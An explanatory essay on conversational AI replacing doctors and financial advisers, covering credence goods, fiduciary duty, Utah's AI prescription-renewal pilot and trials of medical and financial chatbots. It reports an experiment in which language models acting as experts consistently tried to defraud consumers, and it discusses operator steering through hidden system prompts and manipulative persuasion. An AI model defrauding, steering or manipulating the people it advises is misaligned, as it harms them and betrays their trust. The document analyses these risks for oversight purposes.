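# Conversational AI in place of doctors, financial advisers and lawyers, and the risk of influence over the people it advises

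## What doctors, financial advisers and lawyers owe the people they advise

Current chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in dialogue using large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. People now ask them questions they used to ask a specialist, such as whether a mole needs a biopsy, whether to move a pension, or whether a landlord may keep a deposit. A doctor, financial adviser or lawyer answers such questions under a licence and has legal duties to the person asking. Most of those duties do not apply to a chatbot. The answer it gives may be wrong, and it may also serve the interests of someone other than the person asking.

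The duties are much older than the software. They grew out of a difficulty in buying advice that remains however much the adviser knows.

### Why the client cannot check the advice

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) that buyers often cannot tell what a piece of information is worth before they get it, because anyone who knew enough to value it would already have it. This affects patients because physicians sell information in the form of skilled care, and Arrow added that most other professionals do too. People learn about ordinary goods by buying them repeatedly, but few patients have the same grave illness often enough to compare surgeons. In a footnote, Arrow remarked that doctors may once have known little more than their patients, but that behaviour in the market depended on both sides believing that doctors knew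 more. If that is right, an adviser's power depends on how much the client believes the adviser knows, and an adviser who knows rather little can have it too.

Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term credence goods for services of this kind in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A shopper can judge clothes by looking at them and wine by drinking it, two examples from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). The buyer of a credence good can typically tell afterwards whether the service solved the problem, but not whether it was necessary, as Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*. A patient who takes an antibiotic and feels better in a week does not know whether the infection would have cleared by itself. A saver whose fund rose by 6% cannot easily separate the adviser's skill from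 a good year in the market. An employee who settles a dismissal claim never learns what the court would have awarded.

An expert who knows more than the client can exploit this in several ways. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish undertreatment, where the client gets a cheap remedy but needed a thorough one, from overtreatment, where the client gets a thorough remedy but needed only a cheap one, and from overcharging, where the expert bills for work not done. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. This gap does not prove that surgeons exploited patients, because doctors' families may differ from other people in health or in willingness to have surgery. A field experiment in Athens, which Chiu and Karni describe,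 comes closer to isolating the cause. Taxi drivers took passengers who knew the route less well on significantly longer detours.

A small market game shows what such behaviour can cost. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, gave each consumer a big or a small problem with equal probability, and 10 points if an expert solved it. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 points and solves either problem. A cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. Consumers who stay away keep 1.6 points. If no rule binds the expert and the game has only one round, a purely self-interested expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. Consumers can foresee this. At a price *p* they expect

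0.5 × (10 − *p*) − 0.5 × *p* = 5 − *p*

and since prices are whole numbers they will pay 3 at most. Competition brings the price down to that level, where the consumer earns 2 on average and the expert 1. Honest treatment would cost 4 on average and leave 6 points for the two of them to share, so dishonesty destroys half of what the trade could produce.

Darby and Karni trace overprescribing to both the client's ignorance and the expert's dual role. The expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the remedy, because it is cheaper to do both together. A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't sell the remedy, which ought to weaken the motive to overprescribe. The motive returns if the operator, the company that deploys the chatbot, earns money from what the user does next.

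It can still be reasonable for a client to defer to a professional. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson can have good reason to believe something simply because an expert has good reason to believe it, and that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for one-self". Telling clients to check the advice themselves is a weak protection in these fields, because people who seek advice such as a cancer diagnosis usually lack the knowledge to check it.

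### What each protection prevents

Arrow argued that when a market fails in this way, society tends to notice, and institutions outside the market develop to make up for the failure. His examples came from medicine, though he saw strong similarities in law, and the expectations he listed are still recognisable. Physicians hardly advertised or competed openly on price, and patients expected advice about further treatment to be independent of the doctor's own gain.

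Licensing keeps out people who lack the required training. West Virginia's statute of 1882 required a physician to show a diploma from a reputable medical college, ten years of continuous practice in the state, or a pass in an examination. Frank Dent, who had learned the trade by apprenticeship and practised for six years, challenged the law and lost before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). A licence also gives professionals something to lose, since a regulator can take it away. But Arrow recognised that licensing laws exclude imperfect but cheaper substitutes, so expensive physicians spend time on tasks that people with less training could do. The same point is one of the better arguments for medical chatbots, since many people would get no advice at all without an imperfect substitute.

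Informed consent guards against a different failure, in which a skilled expert decides according to his own preferences. A surgeon must explain the material risks and the alternatives, and the patient may refuse, even unwisely. Similarly, a lawyer's client decides whether to settle. But this protection depends on what the expert discloses, and the person being advised can't tell if the expert has left something out.

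Fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act in the client's interest and not one's own. An adviser under this duty must avoid conflicts of interest, where the adviser gains from advice that is not the best for the client, or disclose them fully and obtain the client's consent. A lawyer, for example, may not secretly act for both sides of a dispute. The strength of the duty varies. Canadian courts treat doctors as fiduciaries, while courts elsewhere have been more hesitant. In the United States, registered investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty for as long as the relationship lasts. Many customers can't tell these advisers from brokers, who sell investments, are often paid by commission, and have been covered by Regulation Best Interest since June 2020. That rule requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation, but they generally have no duty to monitor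 the account afterwards.

Confidentiality makes people more willing to disclose the facts that advice depends on. A patient who fears that her employer will hear about her drinking leaves it out, and the doctor then prescribes based on an incomplete history. Lawyer-client privilege goes further than the ordinary duty to keep a secret. A court cannot force the lawyer or the client to reveal what they said to each other to obtain legal advice, with some exceptions, such as when the client seeks help in committing a crime. Without privilege, a client's frank account of what happened could be used as evidence against the client.

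After a loss, a client can recover damages for negligence by showing that the professional fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the loss. The prospect of paying damages discourages carelessness, and the payment shifts the loss to the party who could have prevented it. But an honest, competent professional can give advice that turns out badly and owe nothing. Clients also usually need a second expert to prove the first one's fault, because they lack the expertise to judge the advice themselves. New Jersey requires a sworn statement from a suitable expert supporting the claim of fault within 60 days of the defendant's answer.

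Even so, some experimental evidence supports taking liability more seriously than transparency about what the expert did. When Erlei ran the market game with human players, obliging the expert to solve the problem made the market more efficient, but letting consumers see which treatment they had received did not. In a real lawsuit, though, if the harm exceeds the adviser's assets, those assets limit what the adviser can pay. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on liability in markets for expert services, traces this limit to older work in law and economics.

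Professional markets run partly on ordinary decency, which no statute enforces. In Erlei's experiment, human experts bound by no rules treated consumers better than pure self-interest predicts. Language models in the expert's role consistently tried to defraud consumers, though less so when Erlei wrote a concern for others into their objective. The experiment was a one-round game with abstract payoffs, so it would be rash to read it as a measure of how chatbots treat patients. It does suggest that the same decency cannot be assumed in AI advisers, and that a good deal depends on who writes their objective.

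### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Every adviser tries to influence people, and a doctor who gets a patient to stop smoking has done the job well. The useful distinction is between the means of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers definitions made for language models. It defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

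A financial adviser who wants a sixty-year-old client to sell her shares can persuade her rationally by showing her how far markets have fallen in past crashes, how long they took to recover, and what a fall would do to her income. He manipulates her if he keeps returning to the worst losses until she is frightened and leaves out the recoveries, even if each figure is accurate. He deceives her if he tells her that the fund he prefers has a state guarantee when it doesn't.

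El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, since much real advice mixes sound reasons with pressure. They also say that an argument in technical language the listener cannot follow does not count as rational persuasion, however sound it is, because it gives the listener nothing to reason with. This matters a great deal when experts talk to laypeople.

Philosophers commonly define manipulation as something a person does intentionally and covertly, but it is unclear what either word means for a language model. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative output by the likely effect of the text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work but refers to "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. In their experiments, which covered health and finance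 among other subjects, the researchers still counted manipulative cues in the model's messages, which can be done without determining what the model intends.

Both papers distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On this view, manipulation always causes process harm because it bypasses the person's judgement. For it to cause outcome harm as well, according to Akbulut and colleagues, the attempt must succeed and the resulting change in belief or behaviour must go against the person's own interest. A doctor who gets a patient to quit smoking by inventing a gruesome story has caused process harm but probably not outcome harm. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a system that uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, after which the person develops an eating disorder.

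Manipulating a patient is usually considered wrong even if the patient ends up healthier, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong. Some may doubt that such a patient has suffered any harm worth regulating, but for credence goods there is a more practical reason to look at the process. Clients often cannot tell whether the outcome was bad, so a safeguard that requires proof of a bad outcome will miss many cases in which an adviser exploited their inability to judge it.

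### Wrong advice and steered advice

Suppose a woman asks her bank's chatbot where to put £20,000, and it recommends the bank's own fund. The chatbot may have used an out-of-date figure and understated the fund's yearly charge, in which case the advice is wrong but nobody intended it to be. Now suppose instead that every figure is correct, but the operator has used the system prompt (standing instructions to the model that the user normally does not see) to tell the chatbot to favour the bank's funds, and it never mentions a nearly identical fund at a third of the cost. This second case is steering, because someone other than the user has picked the option the chatbot moves her towards.

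A test of factual accuracy would catch the mistake in the first version but miss the steering in the second. To detect the steering, someone would have to see the instructions, or compare the recommendations given to many users and notice that they lean the same way. Steered advice can also be false, as when a doctor gives a wrong diagnosis to sell the most profitable treatment, or it can happen to be the best advice available. Whose aim the advice serves is a separate question from whether it is right, and from whether the means are manipulative. Professional protections reflect a similar division. Licensing and negligence law deal mostly with incompetence and carelessness, whereas fiduciary duty exists because a competent adviser may be serving someone else's interest.

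### How far the chatbot replaces the professional

How much of this protection a person loses depends on what the chatbot takes over. They lose the least when it only supplements the professional, as when a patient asks it to explain a cardiologist's letter or a lawyer uses it to write a first draft. A licensed professional still sees the case, can correct the chatbot's answer and is responsible for the result.

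At the next level, people consult the chatbot instead of a professional. A tenant might explain a dispute over the deposit and act on the answer without consulting a lawyer. Erlei describes the language model in this role as an expert itself, with expertise that the consumer cannot adequately evaluate. The tenant still decides what to do, but perhaps based only on the chatbot's answer.

At the furthest degree, the system makes the decision itself, for instance by moving savings between funds without asking each time. The person may have agreed to this once, but then has no chance to refuse a particular step. People can move from one degree to another without choosing to. Someone who wanted only an explanation of the cardiologist's letter may feel reassured and cancel the follow-up, and a saver who approves every suggestion without reading it is in effect letting the system decide.

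Licensing, fiduciary duty, privilege and negligence claims all developed for human advisers, whom a regulator could strike off and a client could sue. Which of them still apply when the adviser is a chatbot?

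## AI in place of the clinician

OpenAI said in January 2026 that, by its own count, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, which includes everything from diet tips to chest pain. In a 2024 poll of US adults by KFF, a non-profit that studies health policy, about one in six said they used chatbots at least once a month for health information or advice. Some people also use chatbots as therapists. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot's answer replaces a visit to a clinician, since a patient may read the answer and still see a doctor.

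In Utah, a chatbot now takes part in a decision that the law used to reserve for clinicians.

### Renewing a prescription in Utah

On 6 January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company founded in 2023, would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the programme as the first state-approved one in the country to let AI legally take part in such decisions. A 2024 state law made this possible by allowing Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time, so that the state can test a product those rules would otherwise forbid.

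The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out each step of a renewal. Suppose a woman's prescription for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, has run out. She opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. She must also confirm that she is physically in Utah, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks the name against her verified identity. Next it looks her up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

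The chatbot then asks, as a careful physician would, whether the drug is working and whether she has noticed side effects, started other medicines or supplements, developed an allergy, fallen ill or missed a blood test. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy she chose. If her answers conflict or the case looks complicated, it passes her to a Doctronic physician. She can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system. Doctronic charges $4, and its co-founder Matt Pavelle said the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*).

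The system can renew about 190 common drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The list leaves out controlled substances and injectables, and the system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

Human review is meant to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The contract defines the first phase by number of patients, although Nolan and Becker's Hospital Review both reported that it covers 250 renewals in each drug category, which would mean far more checking.

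Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic, including the ban on unlicensed practice, as long as the company keeps to the contract. The state didn't give the software a medical licence. The division also excused the system from some telehealth duties, including keeping medical records and making them available to the patient, and promised to take no action against a clinician who is named as the prescriber on the system's prescription renewals but never deals with the patient. So a prescription can carry a doctor's name without exposing that doctor to the usual professional discipline. Federal law still applies, and an injured patient can still sue.

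### The dispute over medical oversight

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026 the board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, in a request signed by eleven of its fourteen members. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

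State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The five members of the board overseeing the programme were all AI specialists, none of them doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

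National groups objected mostly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed them to be safe. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also rejected the idea that renewals are routine paperwork. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a critique in the journal *JAMA Health Forum*, raises a separate concern about lost visits. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check on other problems, so even a system that judged every renewal correctly could remove the visit at which a doctor would have found a lump.

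Much of this disagreement is about what the software should be compared with. The board described how good doctors handle a refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the pilot with how refills often happen in practice. Covering clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with only limited review of recent tests. A Utah pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, generally for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Some patients have no doctor to ask; by one estimate in the memorandum, 22.1% of adults in Utah lack a primary care provider.

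The memorandum mainly addressed whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed lisinopril in March, but it can't reliably show the patient's kidney function, her blood pressure since then, or a recent pregnancy, which matters because lisinopril can harm a fetus. The AI office considered requiring access to the record or a free telehealth appointment before renewal. Instead, it requires Doctronic only to recommend one or the other and to write down the reason if the patient declines. A patient who declines can still get the renewal.

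The office's three reasons were that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, that other channels work with similarly limited information, and that the value of the pilot's data would probably outweigh the remaining risks. The first two claims are open to question, partly because of the office's own concessions. An emergency doctor without the record can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. The office also accepted that missing information does most harm in the long-term management of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. The drug list lets Doctronic renew metformin and statins, although the memorandum's own examples of useful laboratory results include kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins.

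The office did ask for more precautions with some drugs. It wanted flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, removed from the list. It also wanted patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and to see a physician at about day 90, with current laboratory results on file. These precautions are sensible, but they came after the system had been running for months. They also restore much of the medical supervision that the pilot was meant to make less necessary.

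### The results so far

The main evidence before launch was Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent-care visits. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether a drug someone has taken for six years still suits them.

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the remaining 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9% they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the rest overcautious.

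A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and often found them acceptable. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. In about 2 of every 100 requests, the system recommended a renewal that neither physician approved. The 97% somewhat overstates how well the system did, because the second physician reviewed only disputed cases and so could raise the figure but not lower it.

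The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The AI office has since started an independent review, which was not part of the original plan. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a better benchmark than the raw percentages. If the independent review confirms this, it would count in Doctronic's favour, but it wouldn't settle whether the renewals were safe, because the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention fainting, both the system and the reviewer could approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

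About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to its update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The update also said that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system, and that the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so no one can yet tell from it how the software performs when no physician checks a renewal in advance.

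In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will refill existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's app scores acne from photographs of the face and chooses a treatment, including for patients who have never had a prescription for it. Physicians will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). For the system to move to a later phase, its decisions must match the reviewers' at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss any case that should have gone straight to a physician. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the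 reviews.

Wrong advice from Nolla's system will probably do less damage than wrong advice from Doctronic's, because acne creams are less dangerous than blood thinners. But Nolla's system gives a commercial interest more room to steer the advice, because it picks from a list of products. Doctronic's can only approve or refuse a drug that a clinician has already chosen, so a commercial interest could influence little beyond the number of renewals. If Nolla's system favoured the more profitable of two suitable creams, physicians could still find every prescription acceptable, and the agreement rate would stay high. Nothing in Utah's results suggests that any system has done this, but the state's benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting it.

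### Where the conversation loses information

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health describe the problem in their own words, rather than answering a fixed list of questions like Doctronic's, and decide for themselves what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well this works in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

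The 1,298 participants, all from the British public, read short medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

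Given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The models had the medical knowledge, but the transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. Many participants left out important details in their first message, much as a patient might mention a headache but not how suddenly it began. A doctor would normally ask about such details. The models also responded inconsistently to small differences in wording, so two people who described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain could get opposite advice. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. It tended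 to appear alongside less likely suggestions, and they had no good way to choose between them.

That last loss is the credence-good problem again, since a person who could reliably pick the right diagnosis from a chatbot's list would need the chatbot less. The loss also makes exam scores a weak guide to how useful a model is to the public. The researchers tried replacing the human participants with patients simulated by another language model, but these simulations did not predict how real people would fare.

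There are good reasons not to apply the 34.5% to today's chatbots. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones are considerably stronger. A model that asked better follow-up questions could get some of the details users leave out, and one that gave a single clear recommendation could be easier to use. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more fully, or less calmly. The method probably does carry over, and anyone who claims that a newer chatbot has solved the problem should test it in conversations with ordinary people.

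### Tests of newer chatbots

Some tests look only at the answers. In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, researchers asked five popular chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and rated about half the answers as problematic. That share is worrying, but it isn't the error rate an ordinary user should expect, because the researchers chose questions likely to draw out misinformation, in fields where it is common, and tested versions from early 2025. The audit is better evidence of how chatbots respond to a user who already leans towards a dubious treatment.

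OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) gives a more favourable picture and suggests how quickly models are improving. The company had 262 physicians write marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, scored 32%, while o3, released about a year later, scored 60%. However, OpenAI was testing its own models. More importantly for the Oxford result, the user's side of each conversation was fixed in advance, so the benchmark can't measure what a real person would have left out or done with the answer.

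Google's researchers tested AMIE, an experimental system for taking a medical history and making a diagnosis, in conditions closer to a real consultation. Trained actors played patients and typed to either AMIE or a primary care physician without knowing which. In the results, published in *Nature* in 2025, AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and specialist physicians rated it higher on most measures of quality. The doctors were at some disadvantage because they don't usually work by text chat. Actors who have studied a case also answer questions more reliably than a frightened or distracted patient. Still, AMIE was built to ask questions. The lack of that skill did a lot of damage in the Oxford trial, and AMIE's success suggests that part of that damage is avoidable.

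Even a product built for health questions can miss emergencies. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT to which users can connect their medical records. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in several variations (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke, but in 52% of the cases that physicians judged to be emergencies it recommended less urgent care, for example an appointment within a day or two for a patient whose breathing was about to fail. It was also more likely to play down a borderline case if the message mentioned that a friend or relative thought the symptoms were not serious. The test used written cases rather than real patients, and OpenAI has changed its models since.

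The favourable and unfavourable results can be reconciled. Current systems seem to contain a great deal of medical knowledge and to perform well when given all the facts. They do worse when the user omits something, frames the question badly or has to judge the urgency alone. People who consult a chatbot instead of a doctor are often in that position, and they may trust the answer anyway.

### The protections a patient loses

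A patient who swaps a clinician for a chatbot loses different protections in Utah's pilots than on an ordinary consumer service.

Licensing is the clearest loss in both cases. Utah has replaced it with a contract the state can cancel at any time, monthly reports, and reviews by physicians. These are an adequate substitute, at least while the state keeps monitoring the program. A general chatbot has no comparable oversight. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is meant to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a user with a rash and no doctor may well use it for both.

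Patients who use AI in place of a clinician still give consent, but in a reduced form. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, explain how it will use their data and give them a way to complain to the state, and patients must acknowledge this before they start. Users of consumer chatbots agree to general terms. Neither process replaces the conversation about risks and alternatives that informed consent requires.

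Doctronic bought malpractice insurance that, by the company's account, holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor. But the AI office found that the company's terms of service included a statement that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the statement and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. It later listed clearer terms on liability among its improvements to the pilot. Without the office's intervention, an injured patient might have had to contest these terms before getting to the question of fault.

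A clinician's duty of loyalty is harder to replace. Utah's contract bars Doctronic from selling patients' data or using it for advertising, even with names removed, which takes away one reason to serve interests other than the patients'. Users of a consumer chatbot depend mainly on the operator's own policies, including those on health advertising.

Medical privacy depends on who holds the information. The main American law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle records for them. It generally doesn't cover a technology company that receives the information directly from the patient. If a woman sends her blood test results to her clinic and also pastes them into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA will usually protect only the clinic's copy. Other rules do apply to the chatbot company, and the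 Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises or conceals certain breaches of health data. OpenAI has promised to keep conversations in ChatGPT Health separate from others and not to train its main models on them, but a company can change its own policy more easily than a hospital can avoid its legal duties.

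## AI in place of the financial adviser

Utah had to suspend some of its rules before software could renew a prescription. In finance, people have been able to let software manage their savings since about 2010, and some of these services buy and sell investments without asking the client each time. Chatbots came later. They usually don't handle the money, but they answer a much wider range of questions.

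### What each system does with the client's data

A robo-adviser turns a questionnaire into a portfolio and then manages it. Suppose a woman of 35 has £20,000 to invest for retirement. The questionnaire covers her goal, her income, when she will need the money and how she would react if her investments fell by a fifth. A formula converts her answers into a risk score, and the score determines which of several ready-made portfolios she gets, typically one made up of cheap funds that track a market index. The software then buys the funds. If a rising market lifts her holding of shares from 70% to 78%, the software rebalances the portfolio by selling some shares and buying bonds until shares are back to 70%.

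*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) notes that robo-advisers in the United States owe their clients a fiduciary duty, so someone who replaces a human adviser with one keeps some legal protection. The questionnaire a robo-adviser uses to choose a portfolio is a weak point, because the portfolio can't reflect a client's coming redundancy if the questionnaire doesn't cover it.

A bank's assistant usually does less. Bank of America's Erica, launched in the bank's app in 2018, works out what a customer is asking for and gives a predefined response. It can draw on the customer's accounts at the bank, for instance to show last month's spending. Because the bank prepares the responses, it can check them in advance, and Erica can't invent a fund's yearly charge as a language model might. The bank also decides which products a response mentions. Lloyds Banking Group announced a more ambitious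 assistant in November 2025. The group promised 21 million app customers personalised coaching on spending, savings and investments, with referral to human experts when needed (Jones, 2025, *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant*).

Users of a general chatbot type whatever they think matters instead of filling in a fixed questionnaire, and the model writes a recommendation rather than selecting a prepared answer. Users then carry out the recommendation themselves at a bank or broker, which gives them time to reconsider before moving any money. But the advice depends on what they chose to mention, and missing details caused much of the poor performance in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots.

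### ChatGPT's access to bank accounts

A newer feature of ChatGPT fills in some of those details from the user's financial accounts. OpenAI previewed it on 15 May 2026 for American subscribers to Pro, its most expensive personal plan. Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. Quartz lists Chase, Schwab and Fidelity among them.

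According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot can read balances, transactions, investments and debts in the accounts a user connects. It can't see full account numbers, move money or change anything in the accounts. Users can also tell it things that no bank record shows, such as a loan from their parents, and it can save these for later conversations. If they disconnect an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but financial details in old conversations stay until the user deletes them.

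On 25 June OpenAI extended the feature to the cheaper Plus plan, still only in the United States. It also plans to let users act on the advice through partners such as Intuit, a financial software company, so that someone who gets a credit card recommendation could apply for the card inside ChatGPT. OpenAI says the feature does not replace professional financial advice.

Access to a user's accounts doesn't guarantee sound advice, as OpenAI's own demonstration shows. In it, a user earning $110,000 asks for help to save a little more. ChatGPT reports that she spent about $1,620 on dining between 1 February and 9 May, suggests a cap of $450 a month, and expects this to save her $150 to $250 a month. But she spent about $500 a month over that period, so the cap would save roughly $50. ChatGPT overstates the savings on shopping and transport in the same way. On the demonstration's figures, the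 whole plan would free about $300 a month, not the stated $705, yet ChatGPT tells her to move $500 a month into savings automatically.

This is an ordinary error, not the result of anyone steering the advice. It is easy to miss because the plan looks precise and draws on real transactions. OpenAI reports that the feature's default model scored 79 out of 100 on a benchmark the company built with more than 50 finance professionals. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't tell whether the model lost points for clumsy wording or for mistakes like this one.

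### How many people ask AI about money

The best-known British figure comes from a survey commissioned by Lloyds, which found that 56% of UK adults had used AI in the previous year for budgeting, saving or information about money, according to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025). Mary McDougall of the *Financial Times* reported a sample of 5,000. Finextra reported that the survey questioned people online, by phone and in person, which should reach some people whom an online panel would miss.

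The 56% includes people who only looked up what a tax-free savings account is, but some uses were closer to an adviser's work. MoneyAge's *28 million adults using AI tools for managing money* reports that 37% of users had sought investment research or recommendations and 39% had asked about future planning, such as pensions. Lloyds also said that users saved an average of £399 a year thanks to AI, though they probably could not know what they would have saved without it. The bank announced its own assistant within days of these results, so it had a commercial reason to show strong demand.

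Estimates of how many Americans use AI for financial advice vary widely. Credit One Bank (2026) surveyed 1,000 people and found that 26% had sought financial advice from an AI app or chatbot in the past year. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of respondents had used AI for financial advice or information within three months. That study recruited people online, where they may be more at ease with AI, and asked a broader question that covered information as well as advice.

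In Credit One's survey, one in five people also said they had made a significant financial decision based primarily on an AI tool's recommendation, which is better evidence of replacement than asking for advice. That share isn't far below the share who had asked AI for advice at all. The two questions may not cover the same period, but the result suggests that many people who ask AI for financial advice also act on it.

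### Suitable portfolios with familiar biases

Researchers have mostly tested AI financial advice on invented clients. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models to suggest portfolios for 64 investor profiles, which differed in attitude to risk, home country, interest in sustainable investing, gender and experience. The models could generally produce suitable portfolios, and larger models adjusted them more to the investor than smaller ones did.

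The portfolios' historical returns matched those of professionally managed benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a model may have learned from its training text which investments had already done well. Some results also pointed to home bias, the habit of investing too much in one's own country, which human investors also have.

In *Biased echoes* (2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann judged older models more harshly. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot how people aged 15, 30 and 50 with different appetites for risk should invest $10,000, and compared the 270 answers with a single fund that tracks the world's stock markets. The models put over 93% into US shares, compared with 59% in the world fund. More than half of the money went into individual shares or actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market, and the recommended funds cost more to own.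 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar biases and recommended even more expensive funds.

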